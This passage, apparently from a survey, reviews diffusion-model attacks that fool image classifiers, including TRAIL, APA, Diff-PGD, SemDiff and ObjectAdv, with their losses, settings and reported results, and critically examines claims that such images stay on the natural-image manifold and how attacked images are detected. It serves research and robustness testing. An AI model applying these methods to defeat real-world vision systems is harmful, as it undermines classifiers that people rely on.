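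TRAIL adapts the model's denoising network, a U-Net, to each photograph. For 100 iterations it adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum of two losses, one that falls as the surrogate loses confidence in the correct label and one that grows with the pixel distance from the original. TRAIL then adds random noise to the photograph for $t^* = 8$ of 80 steps, rather than using DDIM inversion, and the adapted network denoises the result into the attack image. The gradient of the same two losses steers each denoising step, much as in guided generation. Because the noise is random, the starting code doesn't determine the picture exactly, but the noise covers only a tenth of the path, so most of the photograph remains.

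Carrying the gradient back to the weights through every sampling step would again take too much memory, and the random noise would make the gradient unstable. Xue and colleagues instead pick a random step $t_r$ in each iteration, denoise down to it without storing anything, and jump from there to the DDIM estimate of the finished picture. The gradient then passes through the network only once. Unlike ACA's skip gradient, this method keeps the derivative of the noise prediction at $t_r$, but it ignores how the weights affected the earlier steps.

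Choosing $t^*$ involves the same trade-off as choosing DiffAttack's inversion depth. Xue and colleagues tried values from 2 to 10 with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, and found that a larger $t^*$ raised the success rate but lowered the SSIM between the attack image and the original. They also prove that, if the network's noise predictions stay within a certain size, the rebuilt code will very probably lie within a given distance of the original code, and that this distance grows with $t^*$. The proof doesn't show that people would see the same picture.

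With $t^* = 8$, TRAIL fooled its surrogate model in 99.0% to 99.9% of cases. Xue and colleagues judge from sample images that it changes photographs very little, and say it takes no longer than ACA or DiffAttack.

### APA: similarity first, then the attack

TRAIL trains one set of weights both to strengthen the attack and to preserve similarity, so it can gain strength by giving up similarity. Jiang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning the whole U-Net on one picture can also make it forget its earlier training and produce worse images. TRAIL's low learning rate and short noising path probably reduce that danger. Jiang and colleagues instead avoid it with a method called Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), which pursues the two aims one after the other.

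The first stage trains the model to reproduce the photograph. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Training minimizes the diffusion model's usual loss, the squared error of its noise prediction, on this one photograph. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, a little random or adversarial noise in the code visibly changed the rebuilt picture without the correction, but the picture stayed much closer to the original when the correction was used.

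The second stage inverts the photograph into a latent code and attacks that code with momentum and sign steps inside a box, as ACA does. It no longer uses a similarity loss, so only the corrected weights and the box keep the picture recognisable. This separates similarity from the attack during optimisation, but the two aims still conflict, because a model that reproduces the photograph too faithfully would presumably undo the attack as well.

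APA adds guidance during the last denoising steps. Here it faces the problem that AdvDiff ran into, a classifier that learned from clean images and has to judge unfinished ones. Jiang and colleagues give the surrogate a mixture of the original's compressed code $z_0$ and the current estimate $z_0^t$ of the finished one:

$$z_{\text{in}}^t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,z_0^t$$

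When the code is very noisy and the estimate is poor, the surrogate's input is mostly the original photograph. As the noise falls, the estimate makes up more of the input. APA also averages the attack gradient over these intermediate estimates so that the result overfits the surrogate less.

APA has two versions, which differ in how they compute the gradient through the whole denoising path. One uses ACA's skip gradient. The other uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when they are needed. Checkpointing takes more computation but gives the true derivative, including the effects between different parts of the picture that the skip gradient ignores. Comparing the two versions with everything else equal would directly test how much is lost by using the skip gradient.

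### IDATA: invertible diffusion

Null-text optimisation and LoRA both help the model rebuild a photograph that DDIM inversion encodes only approximately. IDATA, an attack from August 2026, instead uses invertible diffusion, in which the code contains everything needed to retrace each step exactly. One general way to make a process invertible is to keep two copies of the code, $a$ and $b$, and change only one at a time. If a step replaces $a$ with $a + h(b)$, subtracting $h(b)$ recovers the original $a$ exactly, however complicated the function $h$ is, because $b$ hasn't changed.

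Exact inversion removes the error in rebuilding an unaltered photograph, which was the main reason for ACA's 500 steps of null-text optimisation. But it doesn't by itself keep the image generated from an altered code close to the original. In ACA, reconstruction was already nearly perfect before the attack began, and the large differences appeared only after the code had changed.

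## How can style, attributes or a single object carry the attack?

An attacker who alters a latent code has little control over what changes in the picture, such as its texture, shape or background. The attacker can instead choose the kind of change first and search only among pictures that differ in that way. The content, such as a particular horse in a particular pose, stays fixed while the texture, colours, lighting or a named attribute varies.

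Write $G(c,s)$ for the picture with content $c$ and style $s$. All the pictures that share one content then form a style manifold,

$$M_c = \{G(c,s) \mid s \in \mathcal{S}\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of styles the attacker allows. The attack looks for a style that makes the target model's label differ from $y$, the correct label of the content. This assumes that $y$ stays correct for every style in $\mathcal{S}$. A style manifold is also different from the image manifold, since some of its members may look quite unnatural.

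### Colour attacks before diffusion models

The simplest style to vary is the colour scheme. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) changes colours only within ranges that people see as natural. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, ColorFool keeps the image's lightness and randomly shifts the green–red and blue–yellow colour channels.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real photographs instead. Their library holds 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. A segmentation program finds what is in the picture, and the attack draws a distribution for each item and mixes them, in proportion to area, into one target. It then recolours every pixel $x$ with the same formula:

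$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the picture and the target, and $T$ is a 3 by 3 matrix. The attack keeps whichever of 50 draws works best against a surrogate, then adjusts each entry of $T$ by up to 0.2. It runs this whole search ten times. Because the same matrix is applied to the whole picture, the sky may not get the colours drawn for the sky.

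Yuan and colleagues found that no-reference quality scores fell only slightly, from 5.03 to 4.94 for technical quality and from 4.46 to 4.36 for aesthetics. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such attacks as fairly natural-looking but limited in their search space. Diffusion models can vary much more than colour.

### Diff-PGD: attacking the denoised picture

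Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, put a diffusion model inside the ordinary PGD loop. Their attack, Diff-PGD, starts from a photograph $x$ and repeats these steps ten times:

1. Add a little random noise to the current picture $x^k$ and denoise it, which gives a cleaned picture $x_0^k$.
2. Give the cleaned picture to the target model and compute the loss on the correct label.
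3. Carry the gradient back through the denoising steps to $x^k$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step from $x^k$, with a step size $\eta$ of 2/255 and a limit of 16/255.

In one line,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^k} L(f(x_0^k), y)\big)\right)$$

The attack optimises the pixels and leaves the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged. It differs from PGD only in that the loss depends on the cleaned picture. The noise covers 3 of 50 steps, which under the usual DDPM schedule gives a standard deviation of roughly 20 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, more than the attack's own limit of 16. Fine, scattered changes tend to disappear in this noise, and the optimisation therefore favours changes that survive denoising. Xue, Araujo and colleagues observed that Diff-PGD's changes were smoother than PGD's and followed the local detail of the photograph more closely.

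Diff-PGD produces two images. The first, $x^n$, is norm-bounded, with every pixel kept within 16/255 of the original. The second is made by noising and denoising $x^n$ once more, and Diff-PGD's developers present it as the realistic one. The procedure doesn't enforce the pixel limit on this second image, although such a short denoising run rarely moves it far. Jiang and colleagues class Diff-PGD as a texture attack because it makes a bounded pixel change and then translates it with a diffusion model.

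A simplified version replaces the derivative through the denoiser with a constant, much like ACA's skip gradient. It cut memory use from about 20 gigabytes to 4 and halved the time to 5 seconds per picture, but still fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. The shortcut is easier to justify here than in ACA because so little noise is added that each pixel of the cleaned picture still depends mainly on the same pixel of the input. ACA applies the shortcut to 50 steps starting from nearly pure noise.

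The evidence on image quality is more limited. Xue, Araujo and colleagues showed 87 people ten sets of three pictures (an untouched photograph, a PGD version and a Diff-PGD version) and asked them to tick all that looked realistic. People chose the Diff-PGD pictures more often than the PGD ones. The researchers didn't ask what the pictures showed, but changes this small are unlikely to make the correct label unclear.

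### Restricting Diff-PGD to a region or a style

The regional version changes only the pixels inside a mask. At every denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original picture at the same noise level, so the denoiser fills in the region to suit its surroundings. In the tests, the mask was a random square covering 16% of the picture, and the 16/255 limit still applied. In the sample pictures, the region blends in better than with a masked PGD attack, but there are no scores to support this.

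The style version has two stages. The first copies the style of a reference photograph onto a chosen region, for example the paintwork of a red car, without consulting the target model. It measures style with Gram matrices. A Gram matrix records how strongly pairs of features in a network, here VGG-19, occur together, but not where they occur. If $G_h$ is the Gram matrix at layer $h$ and $x_s$ the reference, the style loss is

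$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_h \lVert G_h(x) - G_h(x_s)\rVert_2^2$$

Another loss is meant to preserve content. The second stage runs regional Diff-PGD on the restyled picture. Any pixel limit has to be measured from the restyled picture, because a limit measured from the original photograph would undo the new style. The result can therefore end up any distance from the original.

AdvCam, an earlier attack, optimised style, realism and misclassification together. Xue, Araujo and colleagues argue that these three losses are hard to balance. Separating them also lets the denoiser repair a poor style transfer, as it did when the reference image showed only a car door. This comparison, too, consists of sample pictures.

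A version for printed patches drops the pixel limit. It optimises a patch over random positions, backgrounds, sizes and brightness levels, so that it still works when printed and photographed. A patch that began as a green apple made ResNet-50 label a computer mouse "artichoke", and one that began as a cat made it label a backpack "Yorkshire terrier". The second result is less impressive because the photograph contains both a backpack and a picture of a furry animal, and the classifier can give only one label.

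### SemDiff: adjusting named attributes

*SemDiff* (Zeyu Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker list attributes in words, such as "smiling" or "tanned", then searches for a combination that fools the target model. Dai and colleagues argue that guidance late in denoising can alter only surface detail, so SemDiff acts early and alters the deepest layer of the denoising network, where the feature maps are small and describe the picture in general terms. They claim to be the first to attack through this particular layer, but Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, had already used a diffusion model's latent space to change attributes such as colour and context.

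A change to the deepest features changes the noise prediction from $\epsilon$ to $\tilde\epsilon$. SemDiff uses the changed prediction only in DDIM's estimate of the finished picture, and keeps the original one for the noise that DDIM mixes back in:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

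If both terms used $\tilde\epsilon$, the changes would nearly cancel. For example, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.55$, raising the noise prediction by 1 in the first term alone lowers $x_{t-1}$ by 0.74. Raising it in both terms lowers $x_{t-1}$ by only 0.07.

For each attribute, SemDiff trains a small network $F_i$ that outputs a shift of the deepest features. Training uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The change from the plain picture to the edited one should point in the same direction as the change from "face" to "smiling face". A second loss rewards shifts that also make the target model output the wrong label. The attack then keeps these networks, the diffusion model and the starting noise fixed, and optimises only the weight $w_{it}$ of each attribute at each early step:

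$$\min_{w}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\hat x_0), y_a\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\hat x_0), y\big) + \lambda_2 \sum |w_{it}|$$

The first term, a cross-entropy (CE), steers the target model $f$ towards the wrong label $y_a$, the second keeps an auxiliary classifier $g$ predicting the correct label, and the third discourages large changes. SemDiff gives the classifiers the estimate $\hat x_0$, as ScoreAdv does in its attack on face recognition.

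Dai, Liu and colleagues tested SemDiff by making 1,000 pictures for each of four tasks: women's faces that the classifier labels male, dogs that it labels cats, churches that it labels something else, and ImageNet pictures of any class. They ran each task against ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using the same starting noise for every diffusion attack. SemDiff's success rates were between 94.6% and 100%, about the same as those of AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser. It had the best FID in seven of the eight comparisons, such as 26.4 on dogs with ResNet-50, against 30.5 for AdvDiff. The exception was churches with the transformer, where it scored 38.3 against 36.3.

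For the any-class task, the attributes were weather and blur (sunny, foggy, out of focus and so on), which can apply to any subject. But blur causes classifiers to make mistakes even without an attacker, so a fair baseline would apply the same amount of blur without optimising it.

An ablation on the faces raises doubt about what the attributes contain. Attributes are called "adversarial" if they were trained with the loss that rewards wrong labels.

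| Attributes | Success against ResNet-50 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Five, adversarial | 100% | 27.6 |
| Five, ordinary | 76.6% | 36.8 |
| Strong jawline only, adversarial | 99.2% | 29.6 |
| Strong jawline only, ordinary | 45.6% | 33.5 |

Making the jawline stronger with an ordinary edit fooled the classifier less than half the time, whereas the adversarial edit nearly always did. The adversarial edit must therefore change something besides the jawline, probably a pattern of features that happens to affect ResNet-50. The named attributes only partly explain why SemDiff's pictures fool the classifier, though the pictures may well look like ordinary variations in appearance.

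### ObjectAdv: changing the object and keeping the background

Unlike AdvDiffuser, which protects the main object and changes the rest of the image, *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) changes the object and protects the rest. It finds the object using Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps. For each word in the class name, it averages the maps, scales the result from 0 to 1 and keeps the locations above 0.5. For a name such as "monarch butterfly", the mask covers every location selected by either word. Outside the mask, ObjectAdv keeps the original latent code and attention maps.

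Zhao and colleagues change the prompt partway through denoising. The early steps use the true class, which preserves the layout and the object's shape. The last 5 of 50 steps use another class name, supplied by ChatGPT-4. They call it a synonym, but it evidently names a similar, wrong class, since in their example "lorikeet" becomes "cockatoo". Using the wrong name throughout deformed the bird, while the picture made with only the right name looked better but no longer fooled the classifier. The settings list only 5 inversion steps. If the inversion really stops there, there are no early denoising steps to run, and the layout comes straight from the photograph.

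During those last steps, ObjectAdv optimises the part of the code inside the mask for 20 iterations. Its attack and structure losses are nearly the same as DiffAttack's. A third loss makes the object's cross-attention maps less like the originals. A fourth smooths the border by penalising only the broad differences between the old and new self-attention maps around the edge of the mask.

Zhao and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they report these results, where ObjectAdv-I is a fast version that attacks only the last denoising step:

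| Attack | White-box success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.309 | 82.6 | 10.4 |
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 0.767 | 0.137 | 62.6 | 29.9 |
| ObjectAdv | 99.2% | 0.914 | 0.053 | 26.8 | 15.2 |
| ObjectAdv-I | 100% | 0.888 | 0.067 | 29.5 | 4.5 |

The FID column is hard to trust. DiffAttack's score is close to those its developers published, and on their scale untouched photographs score 57.8. An attack can hardly halve that score by making photographs look more natural, so the column probably mixes scores computed against different reference sets.

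SSIM and LPIPS are more informative, but copying the background improves ObjectAdv's scores on both. If the background fills 70% of a picture and matches perfectly, an overall SSIM of 0.914 implies about 0.71 for the object, which is below DiffAttack's average for whole pictures. Scores calculated only inside the mask would show how much the object changes.

The choice of mask also matters. Without a mask, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, with an FID of 39.6. With a mask from SAM, a widely used segmentation tool, the success rate was 96.2% and the FID was 30.4, so the rougher attention maps did better on both measures. Even with a random mask, the attack succeeded 84.6% of the time, which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on changing the object.

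### A horse with stripes

An attacker could edit a photo to give a horse a zebra's coat. The outline, pose and background stay the same, so by the usual division between content and style, only the style has changed. ImageNet has one class for zebras and another, "sorrel", for chestnut horses. If the classifier now outputs "zebra", that may be an error or the correct label for the edited image.

If the horse has only faint stripes, nearly everyone would still see a horse, and the label "zebra" is an error. If it has a complete black and white coat and an upright mane, most people would say zebra, and the attack has produced a flipped label. Somewhere between the two, people disagree about the label. For an edited photograph, one could argue that the animal is still a horse, just as a horse in striped paint is. But a picture that SemDiff generates from noise has no real animal behind it, so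 its class can only be what people see in it.

All three diffusion attacks can run into this problem. In the style version of Diff-PGD, a zebra reference would add stripes before the classifier is used. ObjectAdv could switch from "horse" to "zebra" while the coat is forming, inside a mask that fits the horse. SemDiff comes closest in practice, because its attributes for dogs include a cat's fur, pointed ears and short snout. Its only safeguard is the auxiliary classifier, which may mistake such a hybrid for a dog or a cat just as the target model does. Dai, Liu and colleagues report no test of whether people still saw dogs.

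Whether an edited image keeps its original class depends on the amount of change as well as its kind. In one of the SemDiff examples, the weights for cat fur, ears and snout are all below 0.05, and a dog with slightly more pointed ears is still a dog. To find the limit, researchers could make the same edit at several strengths without any attack and ask people to label the results. They could then restrict the attack to the strengths at which everyone still sees the original class.

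Colour attacks can also change what an object appears to be. Natural Color Fool gives pixels of the same colour the same new colour, so it can't draw stripes on an evenly coloured coat. But it could turn a lemon green, which would make it look much like a lime.

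## Do the altered images stay on the manifold of natural images?

Papers on these attacks often describe the altered images as staying on the manifold of natural images. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* includes this property in its description of an unrestricted adversarial example. *NatADiff* allows changes of any size as long as the image stays close enough to the manifold, although its formal definition omits this condition.

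According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel arrays. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a 150,528-dimensional space, but a scene can vary in far fewer ways, such as the camera angle, the lighting or an animal's pose. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, as the surface of a globe does, and it usually has fewer dimensions than the space around it. At any point, the tangent directions run along the manifold towards other natural images, and the normal directions lead off it. Nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold for photographs, or how many dimensions it has.

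### Four meanings of "on the manifold"

Staying "on the manifold of natural images" can mean that the generator can output the altered image, that the image is probable under the distribution of natural images, that it looks natural, or that it keeps its correct label. Only the last condition makes a misclassified image an adversarial example, and it doesn't follow from the other three. If an attack turns a horse into a flawless zebra, the image meets the first three conditions, but its correct label is now "zebra".

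For some diffusion models, being able to output an image is only weak evidence that the image is on the manifold of natural images. A pixel-based model can output nearly any image, because DDIM inversion with small enough steps finds a code for almost any array of pixels, including a photograph covered in PGD noise. Stable Diffusion is more limited because its decoder builds each image from a much smaller code.

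Probability doesn't settle the label because it adds up all the classes. If horses and zebras are equally common, then

$$p(x) = \tfrac12\,p(x \mid \text{horse}) + \tfrac12\,p(x \mid \text{zebra})$$

If horses and zebras are equally common, a picture with a density of 6 among horses and 2 among zebras (in arbitrary units) has $p(x) = 4$. A picture with the two densities swapped has the same $p(x)$, although the first is three times as likely to be a horse as a zebra and the second is the reverse. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses only the density of the original class in its two-dimensional illustration of attacks. This is closer to checking whether the original label still holds, but a picture can have a fairly high density among horses and an even higher one among zebras.

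High likelihood doesn't guarantee a natural appearance either. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that DenseFlow, a generator that computes exact likelihoods, assigned very high likelihoods to sketches and artistic renditions, which its training data hardly covered.

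In many dimensions, the most probable point can be very different from a typical one. The noise code for a 224 by 224 picture in Stable Diffusion has 3,136 values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The most probable code is all zeros, but a random code has a length of about $\sqrt{3136} = 56$ and almost never comes near zero.

An earlier study, *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), found the opposite pattern. The most probable images were high quality, and the least probable were low quality. The study estimated probability from a GAN's latent codes instead of from pixels, so the result seems to depend on how one measures probability.

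### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all natural images lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. The true class changes at $x_1 = 1.5$. Assume that people judge images off the line by $x_1$ alone. Classifier A outputs "other class" when $x_1 + 5x_2 \ge 1$, and classifier B does so when $x_1 - 4x_2 \ge 1$.

A and B give the same answer everywhere on the line. Natural images don't vary in $x_2$, so training on them provides no basis for choosing a weight of 5 over a weight of −4.

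The shortest attack on A from the origin moves the input a distance of $1/\sqrt{1^2+5^2} = 0.196$, to the point $(1/26,\ 5/26)$ on A's boundary. Nearly all of this change is in $x_2$. The table compares this point with two points on the line.

| Point | Distance from origin | True class | A's output | B's output | A's output after projection onto the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1/26,\ 5/26)$ | 0.196 | original | other | original | original |
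| $(1,\ 0)$ | 1 | original | other | other | other |
| $(1.6,\ 0)$ | 1.6 | other | other | other | other |

A's nearest error doesn't fool B, and setting $x_2$ to zero removes it. The nearest error on the line is about five times as far away, but it fools both classifiers, and setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it unchanged. This second error exists only because both classifiers mislabel points on the line between 1 and 1.5. If better training moved both thresholds to 1.5, no errors would remain on the line, but A would still have an error off the line, 0.294 from the origin.

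The point at 1.6 is a flipped label. An attack that moves along the line has to stop between 1 and 1.5, and this interval narrows as the classifier gets more accurate. Attacks that stay on the manifold should therefore produce more flipped labels against better classifiers, unless something else stops them in time.

### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for both kinds of error in images. They needed a manifold they knew exactly, so they made a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Each FONTS image is defined by its letter, its typeface and a few transformation settings. For any attacked image, a program can therefore search for the settings that give the closest genuine image of the same letter and typeface.

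When Stutz and colleagues attacked these images with PGD, the genuine image closest to the altered one was almost always the original. The altered image was therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle, like A's nearest error. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold with the flat space through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

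They also searched along the manifold by changing an image's latent code. Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde x$ requires that

$$f(\tilde x) \ne y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x)\ \text{ for every other class } y'$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the data. The second condition rules out flipped labels. To meet it in practice, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class on the real datasets, so that the generator for the digit 8 should produce only 8s. On-manifold errors proved much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they made sense to the eye. One attack removed the tail of an 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

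The researchers then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary PGD attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained classifiers. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same mistakes that a classifier makes on new images from the same source as its training data. In the example above, these are the mistakes between 1 and 1.5, while PGD exploits the arbitrary weight on $x_2$.

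The main weakness is the label condition, which holds only to the extent that each generator produces images of its own class. Even in FONTS some labels are doubtful, because letters can rotate by up to 90 degrees and an H on its side may look like a capital I with serifs, which is also in the set. The generators were worse on harder images. Stutz and colleagues describe most of the on-manifold examples of faces as not very realistic, and the link with test error was weaker on pictures of clothing. They expected better generators to help, and diffusion models are much better generators. But a general model such as Stable Diffusion covers every class, so it lacks the safeguard of a separate generator for each.

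### Errors between two spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found that, in an artificial task, even a very accurate classifier can have on-manifold errors near a given input, so such errors may be common near an image even if they are just ordinary mistakes. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to. The attack takes PGD steps and rescales the point to its original length after each one, so the point stays on its sphere and its true label cannot change.

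Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Their attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at a mean distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their explanation is geometric. Let $p$ be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For any classifier, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is then at most roughly

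$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

The errors are farthest from a typical point when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But in many dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface has to extend almost to the equator. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1 in 100 limits the distance from a typical point to the errors to about 0.10, and 1 in 10 million limits it to about 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the limit.

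This may not carry over well to photographs. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 dimensions, so only one direction leads off it, whereas a great many directions are thought to lead off the image manifold. In a similar check on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than this geometry requires.

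The spheres can be classified robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$. Nearly all points on the inner sphere link to each other, while those on the outer sphere stay isolated, and a small change to a test point doesn't alter this pattern. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that a simpler network with unlimited training data learned a boundary with no errors.

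### The assumption behind ACA

ACA inverts a photograph all the way to noise, then changes the resulting latent code. It relies on the manifold more explicitly than most attacks do. Chen, Li and colleagues treat Stable Diffusion as a low-dimensional manifold of natural images and argue that moving along it "inherently guarantees the photorealism of adversarial examples".

Every ACA image is an output of Stable Diffusion, apart from a slight adjustment of out-of-range pixel values. The altered codes also have an ordinary length. ACA changes each value in a code by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. If these changes are unrelated to the original values, they lengthen the code by at most about 0.5%, which is within the normal variation between random codes.

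But two random codes of normal length usually produce two entirely different pictures, so a code of normal length doesn't show that the altered image has kept its subject. Side-by-side comparisons by other researchers support this. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* finds that ACA replaces large parts of the content, and Wang and colleagues describe its changes as fundamental.

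*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial examples, describes another approach, by Zhang and colleagues. It multiplies two densities, one that favours the wrong label and one that favours images close in meaning to the original:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) = p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The second density can come from a generator trained on altered versions of the original that keep its meaning. The attack then stays near the original, not just somewhere among all natural images. This constrains the label more directly, provided that the altered versions keep that label.

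### Guided generation and small pockets of error

AdvDiff adds the target classifier's gradient during denoising and relies on the diffusion model to keep its images natural. *NatADiff* argues that such guidance tends to end in pockets of error very close to the manifold, because the diffusion model pulls the image towards the manifold while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. As evidence, the paper shows an image made with adversarial guidance beside one made without it, and the two hardly differ. This fits the explanation, but a small change could also move the image along the manifold rather than off it.

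To avoid these pockets, NatADiff averages the classifier's gradient over several transformed copies of the image. Averaging alone did not produce natural-looking errors. The paper suggests that it removes the pockets close to the manifold but not those farther away, so guidance may then push the image off the manifold altogether.

### Detecting attacked images with a diffusion model

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model to detect adversarial images rather than create them. They used DDIM inversion to turn attacked and untouched images into noise, denoised them, and trained a network to distinguish the two rebuilt sets. On ImageNet, the network was right 93.2% of the time for PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 1/255, and 99.8% of the time at 8/255. They consider this compelling evidence that adversarial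 examples don't belong to the manifold the diffusion model has learned.

However, the experiment tested whether a trained network can separate two groups of images, not how far they are from the manifold. A network can also separate cats from dogs, and both are natural. Accurate inversion returns almost any image nearly unchanged, so the network may be detecting what remains of the PGD pattern. More steps make the reconstruction more accurate and would preserve more of the pattern, which is consistent with the results. For PGD at 1/255, the network's accuracy was 53% with 250 steps, about the same as guessing, and 96.1% with 2,000.

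The detector also did badly on most kinds of attack that it hadn't seen in training. If it had learned a general sign of being off the manifold, it should have recognised those too. Lorenz and colleagues also trained a version that could usually name the attack, although it confused similar ones such as PGD and AutoAttack. These results suggest that the detector learned the traces of particular methods.

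Lorenz and colleagues' result for DiffAttack matters most here because DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. Their detector was right 99.9% of the time. But these images came from a different dataset and measured 224 by 224 pixels, so Lorenz and colleagues padded them with black along two sides to reach 256 by 256. Unless the untouched images had the same padding, the detector could have told the two sets apart by the border alone. DiffAttack images have also passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which may leave traces. A better test would compare them with photographs that Stable Diffusion had rebuilt without an attack.

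### Drift during the attack

Wang and colleagues, who developed HAM, think an attack can leave the manifold gradually. Once the attack changes the code, the denoising network receives an input unlike those it was trained on and predicts the noise less accurately. The next code is then a little further off the manifold, and the errors add up. HAM attacks at every denoising step, which could make this worse, so it corrects the code each time.

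A circle of radius 1 shows why repeated correction might be needed. A step of 0.1 along the tangent ends slightly outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$ from the centre. Twelve such steps, each at right angles to the current radius, end at a distance of $\sqrt{1.12} \approx 1.058$. A single straight step of 1.2 along the first tangent would end at 1.56, so updating the direction greatly reduces the drift but does not eliminate it. Gilmer and colleagues could eliminate it by rescaling each point, because they knew the exact shape of their manifold.

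HAM can only approximate such a correction. Its projection treats the predicted noise as the normal direction and removes only that direction, but if the manifold is thin, a code with thousands of values has many normal directions. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a gradient carried back through the denoising steps already lies mostly along the manifold, though it depends on assumptions about the manifold's geometry. If the result holds in practice, the projection has little to remove.

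Their direct evidence for drift is that the noise predictions on the clean and attacked paths increasingly diverge, as measured by an inner product. This gap measures how far the attack has moved from one particular photograph's path. But two untouched photographs of different subjects should also give quite different noise predictions, though both are natural. Calculating the inner product for such pairs would show whether the values for single-code attacks indicate an unnatural image or just a different one.

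## Why do these images fool classifiers they were not made for?

An image made to fool one classifier often fools others too, but the rate varies widely between attacks, and even between tests of the same attack. The table below shows how often ImageNet classifiers mislabelled attack images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Any wrong label counts, even if the attack aimed at a particular one. Chen and colleagues publish accuracies for DiffAttack, so their rows show 100% minus the accuracy. The last row is for a newer method, Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), which alters a photograph's compressed code without any denoising (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Transfer Attack*).

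| Attack | Tested by | Starting images | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Generated | 32.5% | 38.6% | 9.3% (ViT-B) |
| AdvDiffuser | Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Generated | 18.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% (ViT-B) |
| DiffAttack | Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Generated | 21.1% | 43.9% | 17.4% (ViT-B) |
| AdvDiff, targeted | Dai and colleagues, 2023 | None | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% (ViT-B) |
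| AdvDiff, untargeted | Dai and colleagues, 2023 | None | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% (ViT-B) |
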